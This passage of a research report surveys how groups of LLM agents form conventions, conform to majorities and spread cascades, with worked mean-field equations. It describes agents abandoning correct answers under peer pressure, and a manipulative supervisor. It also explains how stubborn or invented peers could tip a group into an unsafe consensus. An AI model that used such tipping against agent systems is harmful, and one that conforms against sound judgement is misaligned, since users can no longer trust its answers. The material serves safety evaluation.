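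In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues extended the game to words with social meaning and to many group sizes. (Flint is the same person as Ashery.) They tested eleven word pairs, including {her, his}, {straight, gay} and {Black, White}, on four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. As before, every group consisted of identical agents.

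Most of the games used simulated agents rather than live language models. An agent with two words to choose from and a memory of up to five meetings can be in only 1,365 memory states. Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to say each word in every state, stored the probabilities in a table, and had the simulated agents draw their words from it. Group sizes ranged from two to a million, according to Quadir's account published by City St George's, University of London.

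The shortcut seems sound. In the preprint of their paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared simulated groups with live ones in three cases and found close agreement. They also checked 64 of Phi-4's stored probabilities against sampled answers. Four differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance.

The main comparison used groups of 24, with 1,000 games for each model and word pair. Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

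- **Amplification.** Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose "Mexican" more often than the lean alone would suggest.
- **Creation.** Agents that were neutral between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- **Reversal.** Agents that leaned towards "straight" over "gay" formed groups that favoured "gay".

Both Llama and GPT-4o showed all three effects on these pairs. The standard mathematical model of the naming game can produce only amplification, because its agents have a bias that their memories do not alter. Creation and reversal depend on how a language model's preference shifts with its history.

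The direction of the bias differed between models. On {her, his}, individual agents of all four models behaved almost identically, yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". For every pair, Llama groups settled on the same option in nearly every game, whereas GPT-4o groups showed only mild biases at this group size.

Flint and colleagues call these results "collective misalignment", by which they mean a mismatch between what the agents prefer at the start and what the group chooses. They state that this does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. In this report's terms, it is collective bias. The agents are choosing labels in a points game, and no statement or decision about anyone depends on the result, so a group that settles on "gay" has not expressed a view about gay people.

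### The effect of group size

For every model and pair of options, the group's choice became more predictable as the group grew. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 59.9% of games with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. Two agents were enough to make the result certain for Llama groups choosing between "short" and "tall", while Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White" remained somewhat unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents.

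Group size can also change which word a group favours. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", as did Llama groups of up to five, but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

Chance matters less in a large group. If ten neutral agents make their first choices, the share that says a given word typically differs from one-half by about 16 percentage points. With 1,000 agents, the difference is about 1.6 points. In a small group, either word can therefore start well ahead, and the agents can agree on it within a few rounds, before their memory-dependent lean has much effect. In a large group, neither word gets such a head start, so the lean has time to determine the outcome. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether any consensus among LLM agents reflects reasoning, systematic bias or chance.

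The stopping rule may also contribute to the difference. Flint and colleagues ended a game once 98% of the last 3N meetings had matched, where N is the number of agents. Three agents therefore needed only nine matches in a row. Some small Llama groups that agreed on "straight" might have switched to "gay" if the game had continued.

### The mean-field equation

To explain why large groups become predictable, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field approximation. It ignores which particular partners an agent has met and treats every meeting as one with an agent drawn from the group as a whole. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

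dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The left side is the rate at which the share in state k changes. The term −xₖ counts agents leaving the state, because each meeting writes a new entry into the memory. The double sum counts arrivals. An agent in state i meets one in state j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that the meeting puts the first agent into state k. (An agent whose memory is unchanged by a meeting counts as leaving and arriving at once.)

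A simpler case can be worked by hand. Imagine Llama 3.1 agents that remember only their latest meeting, and let m be the share currently saying M. An agent both says and hears M with probability m², and both says and hears Q with probability (1 − m)². Each kind of mismatch has probability m(1 − m). Using the second-choice probabilities that Ashery and colleagues measured, the share saying M next time is

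0.990m² + 0.003(1 − m)² + (0.951 + 0.005)m(1 − m)

If m starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.487, then 0.474, and eventually levels off at about 0.06, so nearly all of these forgetful agents would end up saying Q. The actual agents, which remembered five meetings, settled on M in all 40 games. Anyone who forecast the convention from the agents' second choices would have named the wrong letter, as Ashery and colleagues also warn in their preprint.

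In the full equation, a fixed point is a set of shares that no longer changes. The two that usually matter are the one where every memory is full of the first word and the one where every memory is full of the second. A fixed point is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance, such as a few agents saying the other word, and unstable if the disturbance grows. Flint and colleagues measured stability with the largest eigenvalue, which is negative at a stable fixed point and positive at an unstable one.

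For Llama and the word pair {straight, gay}, the preprint gives values of 0.255 for agreement on "straight" and −0.060 for agreement on "gay". Only agreement on "gay" is stable, so a large group cannot keep agreeing on "straight" even though its members initially preferred it. For Llama and {less, more}, agreement on either word is unstable, and large groups stay mixed.

For GPT-4o and {White, African}, both states are stable, at −0.616 and −0.918, so the outcome depends on where the group starts. Each stable state has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the group moves towards it. Neutral GPT-4o agents start in the basin of "African". A few chance choices can move a group of three into the basin of "White", but this almost never happens in a group of 1,000. The share of games won by "African" therefore rises from 0.599 in groups of three to 1.00 in groups of 1,000.

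The equation assumes that any agent can meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) instead places agents with the same measured probabilities on networks. The equation also assumes identical agents, but real systems may mix models. In the mixed groups studied in *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), the stronger model's word prevailed, apparently because larger models stick more firmly to the majority in their memory.

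### Testing at several group sizes

These findings undermine the common shortcut of testing one agent and one group and attributing the difference to interaction. A tester who ran Llama on {straight, gay} with four agents would find no reversal and could wrongly conclude that larger groups would show none either. Baronchelli, the senior author of both studies, told Quadir that testers "have to sweep the range" of group sizes.

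Small groups cost little to run, but detecting a bias in them takes many games. In 20 games with three GPT-4o agents, "African" would win about 12, and 20 flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about half the time. With 100 agents, the bias would be obvious in 20 games. A sensible test would therefore include the group size the developer plans to deploy and several smaller and larger sizes, with enough small-group games to distinguish a bias from luck.

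Live tests become expensive well before 10,000 agents. Stored probabilities avoid this expense in the naming game because an agent has only 1,365 possible memories. The possible memories of an agent that reads emails or writes code can't be listed in this way, so its developers would have to simplify its behaviour first and then check, as Flint and colleagues did, that the simplified groups behave like live ones. Flint and colleagues also made the game somewhat more realistic by letting the agents give short reasons for their choices. Groups of neutral agents still developed biases, which strengthened with group size, but reversal needs further testing in that setting.

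The thresholds cannot be assumed to apply to current systems, because the models in the group-size study date from 2024 and early 2025, and the results differed sharply even among those four. Group size may also have different effects in other tasks. Flint and colleagues cite research in which agents that could see the whole group's opinions failed to agree beyond a certain group size, while *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the pull of the majority held steady or grew slightly between 20 and 500 agents.

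## Conformity and majority-following

In the naming game, an agent learns only what its latest partners said. Many systems show agents more, such as a vote count, a thread of earlier answers or a list of what every other agent has decided. If agents lean towards the option that most others hold, each agent that switches enlarges the majority that the next one sees, and a small early lead can grow into a consensus. The same tendency then keeps the consensus in place, because an agent that would otherwise choose differently sees that every other agent disagrees. How easily a group gets stuck depends on how strong this tendency is compared with the agents' own preferences. Researchers have measured both and disagree about which matters more.

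### One agent against a wrong majority

The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people sometimes misjudge the length of a line in plain view after others give the same wrong answer. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) gave a similar test to language models that can read images. The models compared lines, colours or numbers of dots, and chose between two answers. The prompt listed the answers of up to ten earlier participants, usually all wrong. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to the wrong answer.

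Without the list of answers, the models were almost always right. Most models became steadily more likely to err as they were shown more wrong answers, and some became almost certain to err. People's error rate usually levels off at 30–40% after three or four wrong answers.

Qwen2.5 32B conformed far less when a fifth of the listed answers were correct than when the listed answers were unanimously wrong, and hardly at all when half were correct. Conformity also rose as the colours became harder to tell apart, but a model's confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect. Models conformed more when the other participants were described as "scientists" and "judges" than when they were described as "kids" and "chatbots".

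The other participants in this test were only lines of text, so the test measures how a single agent responds. To learn how a group behaves, researchers have to feed each agent's answer into the others' prompts.

### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. *Science Advances* published the peer-reviewed version in 2026. Groups of agents chose between two meaningless labels, the letters k and z, and started evenly split. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others (described as its friends) with their current choices, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and received no reward, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree. The program often swapped the two letters to cancel any slight preference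 for one of them.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, within about ten choices per agent. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

To describe the state of a group, De Marzo and colleagues use its average opinion m, the number of agents holding one option minus the number holding the other, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to +1, and a 60–40 split gives 0.2. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then approximately

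P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to +1. The majority force β measures how strongly an agent is drawn to the option most others hold. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random. At β = 1, it joins a 60% majority about 60% of the time, so the majority stays about the same size. At β = 3, it joins 77% of the time, so the majority grows. A majority can therefore sustain itself only if β is greater than 1.

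Physicists use the same formula for the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to align with the average of all the others. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that he was surprised how uniformly the models followed it. The preprint reports one exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went slightly against small majorities. The good fit is also less remarkable than the comparison with magnets suggests, because the formula is algebraically the same as the logistic curve that statisticians routinely fit to choices between two options. The formula is useful in practice because one number, measured from single choices, predicts whether a whole group will agree.

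### Critical group size

Full agreement requires more than β > 1, because agents still dissent occasionally. When everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents will then contain about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This falls to one when

β = ½ ln N

which is the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive from the size of the group's random fluctuations. It is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, the time to reach full agreement grows slowly with group size, but below it the time grows exponentially, and a large group will in practice never agree completely. The critical group size is the size at which a model's majority force equals the threshold.

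| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

In one demonstration, researchers took 150 Llama 3 70B agents, separated those that still disagreed after about ten choices each, and repeated this with the resulting groups. The large groups kept splitting, but smaller ones, including one of 25, agreed and did not split further.

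In most of the models, the majority force weakened as the group grew. The models counted as accurately in long lists as in short ones, so poor counting doesn't explain the decline. Critical group size rose with scores on a general knowledge test, but this trend comes from a handful of models.

AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly maintain a relationship. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, urges caution about the comparison because people coordinate through language, relationships and institutions, while these agents only saw a list of simple choices. Agreement on a letter also doesn't show whether a thousand agents could divide up a job.

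All ten models date from 2023 or the first half of 2024, and their critical sizes may not apply to later models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, a 2026 preprint by a team also led by De Marzo, reports that the majority force did not weaken in larger groups of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B or GPT-5 mini. If the majority force β stays constant as the group grows, the critical size is e^(2β), or about 400 agents at β = 3 and 3,000 at β = 4. The newest models in that preprint, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are small, cheap versions that the researchers ran with reasoning at its minimum or switched off. Models that reason at length before choosing may respond to a majority differently.

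### When the majority opposes the agents' own bias

Agents were meant to have no preference between the letters k and z. The 2026 preprint replaces the letters with 100 pairs of opinions, so that agents do have a preference. Most pairs are political, such as "gun control" and "gun rights", and six are trivial, such as "cats" and "dogs". The researchers tested nine models, mainly in groups of 50, and again showed each agent what all the others supported.

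Two forces now act on an agent, the pull of the majority and its own bias, h. The response rule becomes

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

A positive h favours the first option. The agent is undecided when m = −h, so a 60% majority for the second option cancels a bias of h = 0.2.

Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification when they started evenly split. When 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification, some groups still settled on self-identification, while others moved to near-unanimity for biological sex classification. When 90% did, practically all stayed there. Gemma groups always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whatever the starting split. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents did not get stuck with the starting majority on the gender pair.

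The theory explains the difference. A group can remain stuck against its bias only if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is about 0.14 at β = 1.5 and 0.43 at β = 3, so a stronger majority force can hold a group against a stronger bias. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers checked the prediction by starting groups with 95% of agents against their bias, using 20 random pairs for each model. The limit correctly separated groups that stayed there from groups that returned.

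Five differently worded prompts all produced the S-shaped curve, but they shifted β and h enough to move some pairs across the limit. A developer would therefore need to certify a group again after rewriting its instructions.

The preprint calls a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, so a group that prefers cats but gets stuck on dogs counts as misaligned. This report reserves the term for outcomes contrary to human values, and people disagree about many of the political pairs. The experiments show a mechanism that could produce collective misalignment in this stricter sense if the agents are biased towards the safe option but the majority is on the unsafe one.

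### An illustration with safe and unsafe choices

Suppose agents choose between a safe and an unsafe action, with β = 3 and h = ⅓, and m runs from −1, when all choose the unsafe action, to +1, when all choose the safe one. An agent that sees the others evenly split (m = 0) picks the safe action with probability ½[tanh(1) + 1], or 88%, so a tester might well consider it fairly safe.

The table gives the chance that the next agent asked will choose the unsafe action.

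| Unsafe share of the group | Chance that the next agent chooses unsafe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 76.5% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 94% |
| 97.6% | 97.6% |
| 100% | 98% |

When 70% of the agents in a group are unsafe, the next agent is unsafe only 60% of the time, so the unsafe share shrinks. At 80%, the next agent is unsafe 83% of the time, so the share grows. A group that starts more than about 77% unsafe tends to end up near 98% unsafe, while one that starts below that point becomes almost entirely safe.

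The resting points are the solutions of

m = tanh(3m + 1)

because tanh(3m + 1) is the average value, counting safe as +1 and unsafe as −1, of the choice an agent makes when the group is at m. There are three solutions: m ≈ 0.999 (almost all safe), m ≈ −0.530 (76.5% unsafe) and m ≈ −0.952 (97.6% unsafe).

A resting point is stable if agents react to a small change in the group with a smaller change of their own. The slope of the curve, 3(1 − m²), is the ratio of the second change to the first. At the unsafe end the slope is 0.28, so if a few agents switch to safe and raise m by 0.01, the next choices average only 0.0028 above the resting point and the group returns to it. The safe end is also stable, with a slope of about 0.004. At the middle point the slope is 2.2, so any small departure grows.

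In a finite group, chance can eventually break the unsafe consensus. Fifty agents following this rule exactly would need about 1,200 choices each, on average, to escape it. A group of 100 would need tens of thousands each, far more than most tests would run.

Safer agents would remove the trap, but how safe they need to be depends on the strength of the majority force, β. The unsafe state disappears if agents choose safely at least 93% of the time when the others are evenly split at β = 3, or at least 99.8% of the time at β = 5. A single agent's safety score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how that agent reacts to a majority.

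### Tipping a group with stubborn agents

A group needs some push to reach an unsafe majority. In the preprint, the experimenters provided one by adding stubborn agents, the equivalent of the naming game's committed agents, and later removing them. In the example shown, they added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 Gemma agents that favoured gender self-identification. The ordinary agents changed sides and did not change back after the stubborn ones were removed, although none of them had any memory of the episode. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents caused only a temporary change.

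The preprint also reports that a stubborn minority of less than 10% can overturn a consensus "in some cases". It associates these low thresholds with opinion pairs deep inside the region where groups can get stuck, but its own equation gives higher thresholds there. For agents with no bias, the number of stubborn agents needed is about 10% of the ordinary group at β = 1.5, where the consensus is weaker, and 32% at β = 3.

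Bias makes the thresholds very unequal. In the safe-and-unsafe illustration, it would take about 40 stubborn unsafe agents to tip a safe group of 50, but three stubborn safe agents would be enough to bring the same group back from the unsafe state. A few agents can redirect a whole group when they push in the direction of its bias, which may be an easy way to repair it. An attacker pushing against the bias would need many more, unless the agents were nearly indifferent to begin with.

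An agent responds to the opinions it sees, so a minority that posts more often, or that a ranking algorithm promotes, could have the effect of a much larger group. An attacker might even do without real agents by showing the target an invented list of peers. Bellina and colleagues' visual test shows that an invented majority can change a model's answer, although changing its behaviour on a harmful request may be harder.

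### Evidence that bias matters more than influence

De Nobili (2026) reaches a different conclusion in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. De Nobili placed agents on a square grid and showed each one only the "yes" or "no" states of its four neighbours before asking which state it would like to have. The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B over a wide range of sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's output is.

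The fitted rule gives the log-odds that an agent says "yes" (the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no"):

log-odds of "yes" = 2(h̃ + J̃k)

Here k is the number of neighbours saying "yes" minus the number saying "no", from −4 to 4. J̃ measures each neighbour's influence, and h̃ the agent's bias. For Llama at the lowest temperature, J̃ was about 0.35 and h̃ about 2.8. Even when all four neighbours say "no", the formula gives a 94% chance that the agent says "yes". Neighbours had almost no influence on Phi agents at any temperature, and little on Mistral agents.

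De Nobili describes the Llama bias as nearly an order of magnitude stronger than the influence of neighbours, but this compares the bias with a single neighbour. All four neighbours together have an influence of 1.4, which is half as strong as the bias and too weak to overcome it.

De Nobili also looked for a phase transition, an abrupt change from disorder to order like the one in a magnet as it cools. In the standard model of a magnet on a grid, fluctuations peak at the transition, and the peak's height grows as the grid's width to the power 1.75. The measured powers were 1.02 for Llama, 1.75 for Phi and 2.01 for Mistral. Phi's match must be a coincidence, because its agents barely influenced one another. De Nobili concludes that the groups had no true transition. They gradually became less uniform as randomness overcame a bias that all the agents shared.

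### Comparing the two accounts

The experiments differ in nearly every feature that could affect the result.

| | *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* | De Nobili |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | The opinions of all the others | The states of four neighbours |
| Options | 100 pairs of opinions | "Yes" and "no" |
| Models | Nine, with open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and two commercial ones | Three open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters |
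| Sampling temperature | 0.2, with checks at 0.1 and 0.5 | From 0.05 to about 3.2 |

The results can be put on a common scale because De Nobili's formula is the same as the one for opinion pairs if m is the average state of the four neighbours, β = 4J̃ and h = h̃/4J̃. The Llama figures become β = 1.4 and h = 2. At that majority force, a group can get stuck against its bias only if h is below about 0.11. The calculation ignores the grid, but h is so far above this limit that the conformity theory would also predict that the group follows its bias. The preprint on opinion pairs likewise found no lock-in for Llama 3.1 8B on the gender pair.

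The labels probably explain much of the disagreement. De Marzo and colleagues used letters because they had found a strong preference for "yes" over "no". De Nobili's experiment is therefore good evidence that a shared bias can look like collective agreement, but weak evidence that models ignore majorities in general. The absence of a phase transition doesn't rule out lock-in. In the illustration above, the group can get stuck even though the agents have a clear bias.

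An experiment that varied one feature at a time would settle much of this. Researchers could test Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B both on De Nobili's grid and in groups where every agent sees all the others, labelling the options with "yes" and "no", neutral letters or opinion pairs in each setting. Some groups should start in agreement against the agents' bias, since an even split would not show whether groups can get stuck there. If influence stayed weak on the grid with neutral letters, the likely cause would be that agents see only four neighbours, whereas a change to strong influence would point to the labels. The rest of the prompt would have to stay fixed, because De Nobili reports that changes to it can dramatically alter the balance.

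As De Nobili points out, agreement among copies of one model adds little evidence if they all share a bias. But agents that copy a majority are no more independent than agents that share a bias, and Bellina and colleagues' models gave up correct answers to agree with the group. De Nobili's further claim that agreement carries real weight when mutual influence is the stronger force therefore doesn't follow. A system that uses agreement as evidence should collect each agent's answer before the agents see one another's.

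### Peer pressure in moral judgements

Conformity also appears in more realistic tasks than choosing from a list. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports it "with non-trivial frequency" among agents that plan together, negotiate or share resources.

*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of agents discussing moral questions. The agents rated 90 statements from 1 to 7, including some about harming a few people to benefit many and others about making sacrifices for strangers. In each group, six agents answered in turn for four rounds and read one another's answers and one-sentence reasons. The researchers compared the groups' final ratings with those of single agents given the same prompt and also told that they belonged to a group. The groups often took stronger positions than the single agents, with ratings closer to the ends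 of the scale.

A separate language model read the reasons that agents gave when they converged and classified some as peer pressure.

| Group | Converging answers classified as peer pressure |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% |
| One agent from each model | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.2% |

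In another arrangement, agents communicated only through a supervisor, which summarised the others' answers. The peer-pressure rate rose from 28.5% with an ordinary supervisor to 43.9% with one instructed to change the agents' minds. Erisken and colleagues suggest that the hostile supervisor made agents rely more on their peers. But these agents knew their peers' views only from the supervisor's summaries, and the hostile supervisor was also instructed to make them converge, so the experiment can't separate peer pressure from the supervisor's skilful persuasion.

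The percentages measure what agents wrote, and a model's stated reason may differ from what changed its answer. A Gemini agent could follow the majority without mentioning it, and a Claude agent could mention the other agents only as a polite convention. The prompt also told agents to consider one another's answers, and the researchers chose it because it usually produced agreement within four rounds. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and most are small. A stronger test would follow Bellina and colleagues in giving a model the same moral question with different invented majorities and measuring how far its rating moves.

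## Can a group's behaviour be predicted from one agent?

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* describes collective failures as "invisible to component-level evaluation", yet it calculates its tipping points from the choices of individual agents. Flint and colleagues likewise write that single-agent evaluations miss some dynamics, but they reproduce the behaviour of whole groups from a table of one model's responses. These claims and methods are compatible only if the single-agent tests that miss group behaviour are different from the ones used to predict it.

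### The argument against single-agent tests

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No agent shows the outcome when it is alone.
2. Tests of single agents record only what an agent does alone.
3. Such tests therefore cannot reveal the outcome.

The first premise is true of many outcomes, including the naming-game bias that agents with empty memories never showed. The second is false of some tests, and if those tests are allowed, the conclusion no longer follows. A tester can simulate a group for a single agent by writing the messages that other agents would send. Bellina and colleagues did this with invented wrong answers. KAIROS, a benchmark from *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), also does this by giving one model the simulated history of a quiz contest with other players before asking it the current question.

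Testing a whole group also does not show, by itself, whether its behaviour could have been predicted from one agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent systems, finds that evaluations often show a failure without isolating what interaction contributed to it. It counts six evaluations that compare the group with a run involving a single party.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* supports a stronger version of the argument. Its agents are each safe on every input but unsafe as a pair, so both would still pass if tested with simulated messages. But a tester can record what each agent does as well as whether it passes. In the earlier password example, comparing records of what each agent sends and posts would reveal the leak. The proof rules out inferring a group's safety from separate verdicts on its members, but it leaves open whether a tester can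 work out a particular group's behaviour from how its members respond.

### Measuring how an agent responds to its contacts

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried to predict a group's behaviour from one agent in information cascades, where agents act after seeing others act and may lead still others to follow. The action in their study was sharing a political post.

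Each network had 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Two kinds of network linked agents at random, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with five. In a third kind, each new agent linked to three existing ones, which produced a few hubs, the largest with 155 contacts.

At the start, some randomly chosen agents, the seeds, shared the post. Any agent with a contact who had shared it then saw the post and a line stating how many of its contacts supported it, and answered YES or NO to sharing it. The prompt described the agent as a social media user trying to maximise engagement. An agent that declined got another chance whenever more of its contacts shared the post. Agents could not withdraw a share. The cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

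The agents had no memory, so each answer depended only on the post, the agent's number of contacts, k, and how many of them had shared the post, m. This let Baumann and Starnini measure the response rule without running a group. They gave the model the same prompt 200 times for each combination of m and k. The proportion of YES answers is f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have shared it.

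When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 28–34% of them had (six or seven contacts), but an agent with 152 contacts needed only 8–12% (12 to 18 contacts). The threshold for sharing was therefore neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number of contacts.

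### A cascade worked by hand

An example with six agents shows why the number of contacts matters. Suppose A and B are each linked only to C. C is also linked to D and E, and D, E and F are all linked to one another. C then has four contacts, D and E have three each, and F has two.

Under the invented rule, an agent with four or more contacts shares once a quarter of them have shared, and an agent with fewer contacts shares once half of them have. Only agent A has shared at the start. The table compares this full rule with two rules that each apply a single fraction to all agents.

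| Round | Full rule | A quarter for everyone | Half for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C shares (1 of 4) | C shares | C declines |
| 2 | B shares (1 of 1); D and E decline (1 of 3 each) | B, D and E share | |
| 3 | No new sharers | F shares (2 of 2) | |
| Final number of sharers | 3 | 6 | 1 |

No single fraction gives the correct answer of three. If the required fraction is a quarter or less, C shares and everyone else follows. If it is higher, C declines and the cascade never starts. Requiring a fixed number of sharing contacts fails too, because all six agents share if the number is one and only A shares if it is two.

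LLM agents respond probabilistically, so the result is uncertain. If D and E each have a 0.2 chance of sharing when one of their three contacts has shared, the cascade stops at three sharers in 64% of runs (0.8 × 0.8) and goes further in the rest.

Repeated chances also add up. Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.2 after one contact shares and, if it declined then, with probability 0.5 after a second does. By that point it has shared with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. In general, the chance that an agent has shared by the time m of its k contacts have is

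F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

### Predicting the tipping point

Baumann and Starnini used the measured responses to make predictions in two ways. They ran simulations that replaced each call to the model with a random draw from f(m, k). They also used a mean-field calculation for cascades, the same general approach that earlier studies had applied to conventions and majorities. The calculation finds q, the probability that a link leads to an agent that has shared:

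q = s + (1 − s) Σₖ rₖ A(k, q)

Here s is the proportion of agents that are seeds, and rₖ is the proportion of links that lead to an agent with k contacts. A(k, q) is the chance that such an agent shares if each of its other k − 1 contacts has shared with probability q. It is the average of F(m, k) over the possible values of m. To solve the equation, one starts with q = 0, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with each new value until q stops changing.

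Suppose every agent in a very large random network has four contacts and shares once two of them have. An agent reached through one link needs two of its other three contacts to share, so A = 3q² − 2q³. With 10% seeds, q settles at 1/6 and about 22% of all agents end up sharing. Above a seed share of 1/9, or about 11.1%, the low solution disappears, q rises to 1, and everyone shares. Raising the seed share from 10% to 12% therefore turns a small cascade into a complete one.

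Baumann and Starnini define the tipping seed as the seed share at which the cascade reaches at least half the agents. The table gives their predictions from f(m, k).

| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 3 contacts has | Tipping seed, random network with 2 contacts on average | Tipping seed, random network with 5 contacts on average | Tipping seed, network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
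| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.02 | Not reached by 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The live populations tipped at seed shares close to the predicted ones. On the random network with five contacts, the shares ranged from 5.9% to 20.6%, compared with a predicted 5.8% to 21.1%. On the network with hubs, they ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, compared with a predicted 4.4% to 13.3%.

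The gun post spread so easily on the sparsest network because agents with few contacts often shared it after seeing a single sharer. Early on, each new sharer there led an average of 0.79 further agents to share, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. At an average of 1, even a very small group of initial sharers could spread a post through the whole network.

The fit was imperfect. The police post spread slightly earlier in the live populations than predicted from its measured response, and on both random networks the live results were closer to a cruder prediction that left out the number of contacts.

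### Why the fraction alone fails

Many threshold models of contagion assume that whether an agent shares something depends only on the fraction of its contacts who are sharing it. *Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks* (2015) writes the best-known of these models, by the sociologist Watts, as F(m, k) = C(m/k), where m is the number of contacts sharing, k is the total number of contacts, and C(m/k) is the proportion of agents whose threshold is no higher than m/k. The formula gives the same result for 2 sharing contacts out of 10 as for 20 out of 100.

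To test this assumption, Baumann and Starnini averaged their measured curves into one that depended only on the fraction of an agent's contacts who had shared. The average weighted each number of contacts equally, so on the network with hubs, agents with ten or more contacts contributed 94% of it despite being 11% of the population. The averaged rule therefore made every agent respond much like a hub, and it predicted cascades from seeds of 1% or less, when the full rule required 4–13%. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the averaged rule instead underestimated sharing. It put the chance of sharing at 0.45 when one of three contacts had shared, compared with the measured 0.82, and missed the large cascade.

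An unweighted average of the curves is a weak baseline because it gives a rare hub as much weight as thousands of ordinary agents. The average error in the final size fell from 14 percentage points to 9 when each curve was weighted by how many agents it applied to, and to 7.6 when it was weighted by how often a link led to such an agent. Some error remained for every post and network.

Baumann and Starnini also gave every agent the response they had measured with 155 contacts, to imitate a measurement made in one large group, as in De Marzo and colleagues' work. The post spread widely in every network from the smallest seed when they applied this response by fraction, but hardly spread beyond the seeds when they applied it by number. This is evidence against applying a large-group measurement to a network. It does not count against De Marzo and colleagues' own predictions, which concerned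 groups where every agent saw all the others.

As Baumann and Starnini acknowledge, agents that see only m and k should behave as f(m, k) predicts. The full rule's success is therefore less surprising than the failure of these shortcuts. The experiment is most useful for showing how wrong a forecast can be when the tester leaves out one variable.

### What prediction still requires

Predicting a group's behaviour requires knowing which agents interact as well as how one agent responds. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* reports that the same word usually won the naming game on every network. In one exception, groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other, but "he" won 95% of games when each agent had four fixed contacts. On networks with hubs, the share of committed agents typically needed to overturn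 a convention was 3% of the population if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest contacts.

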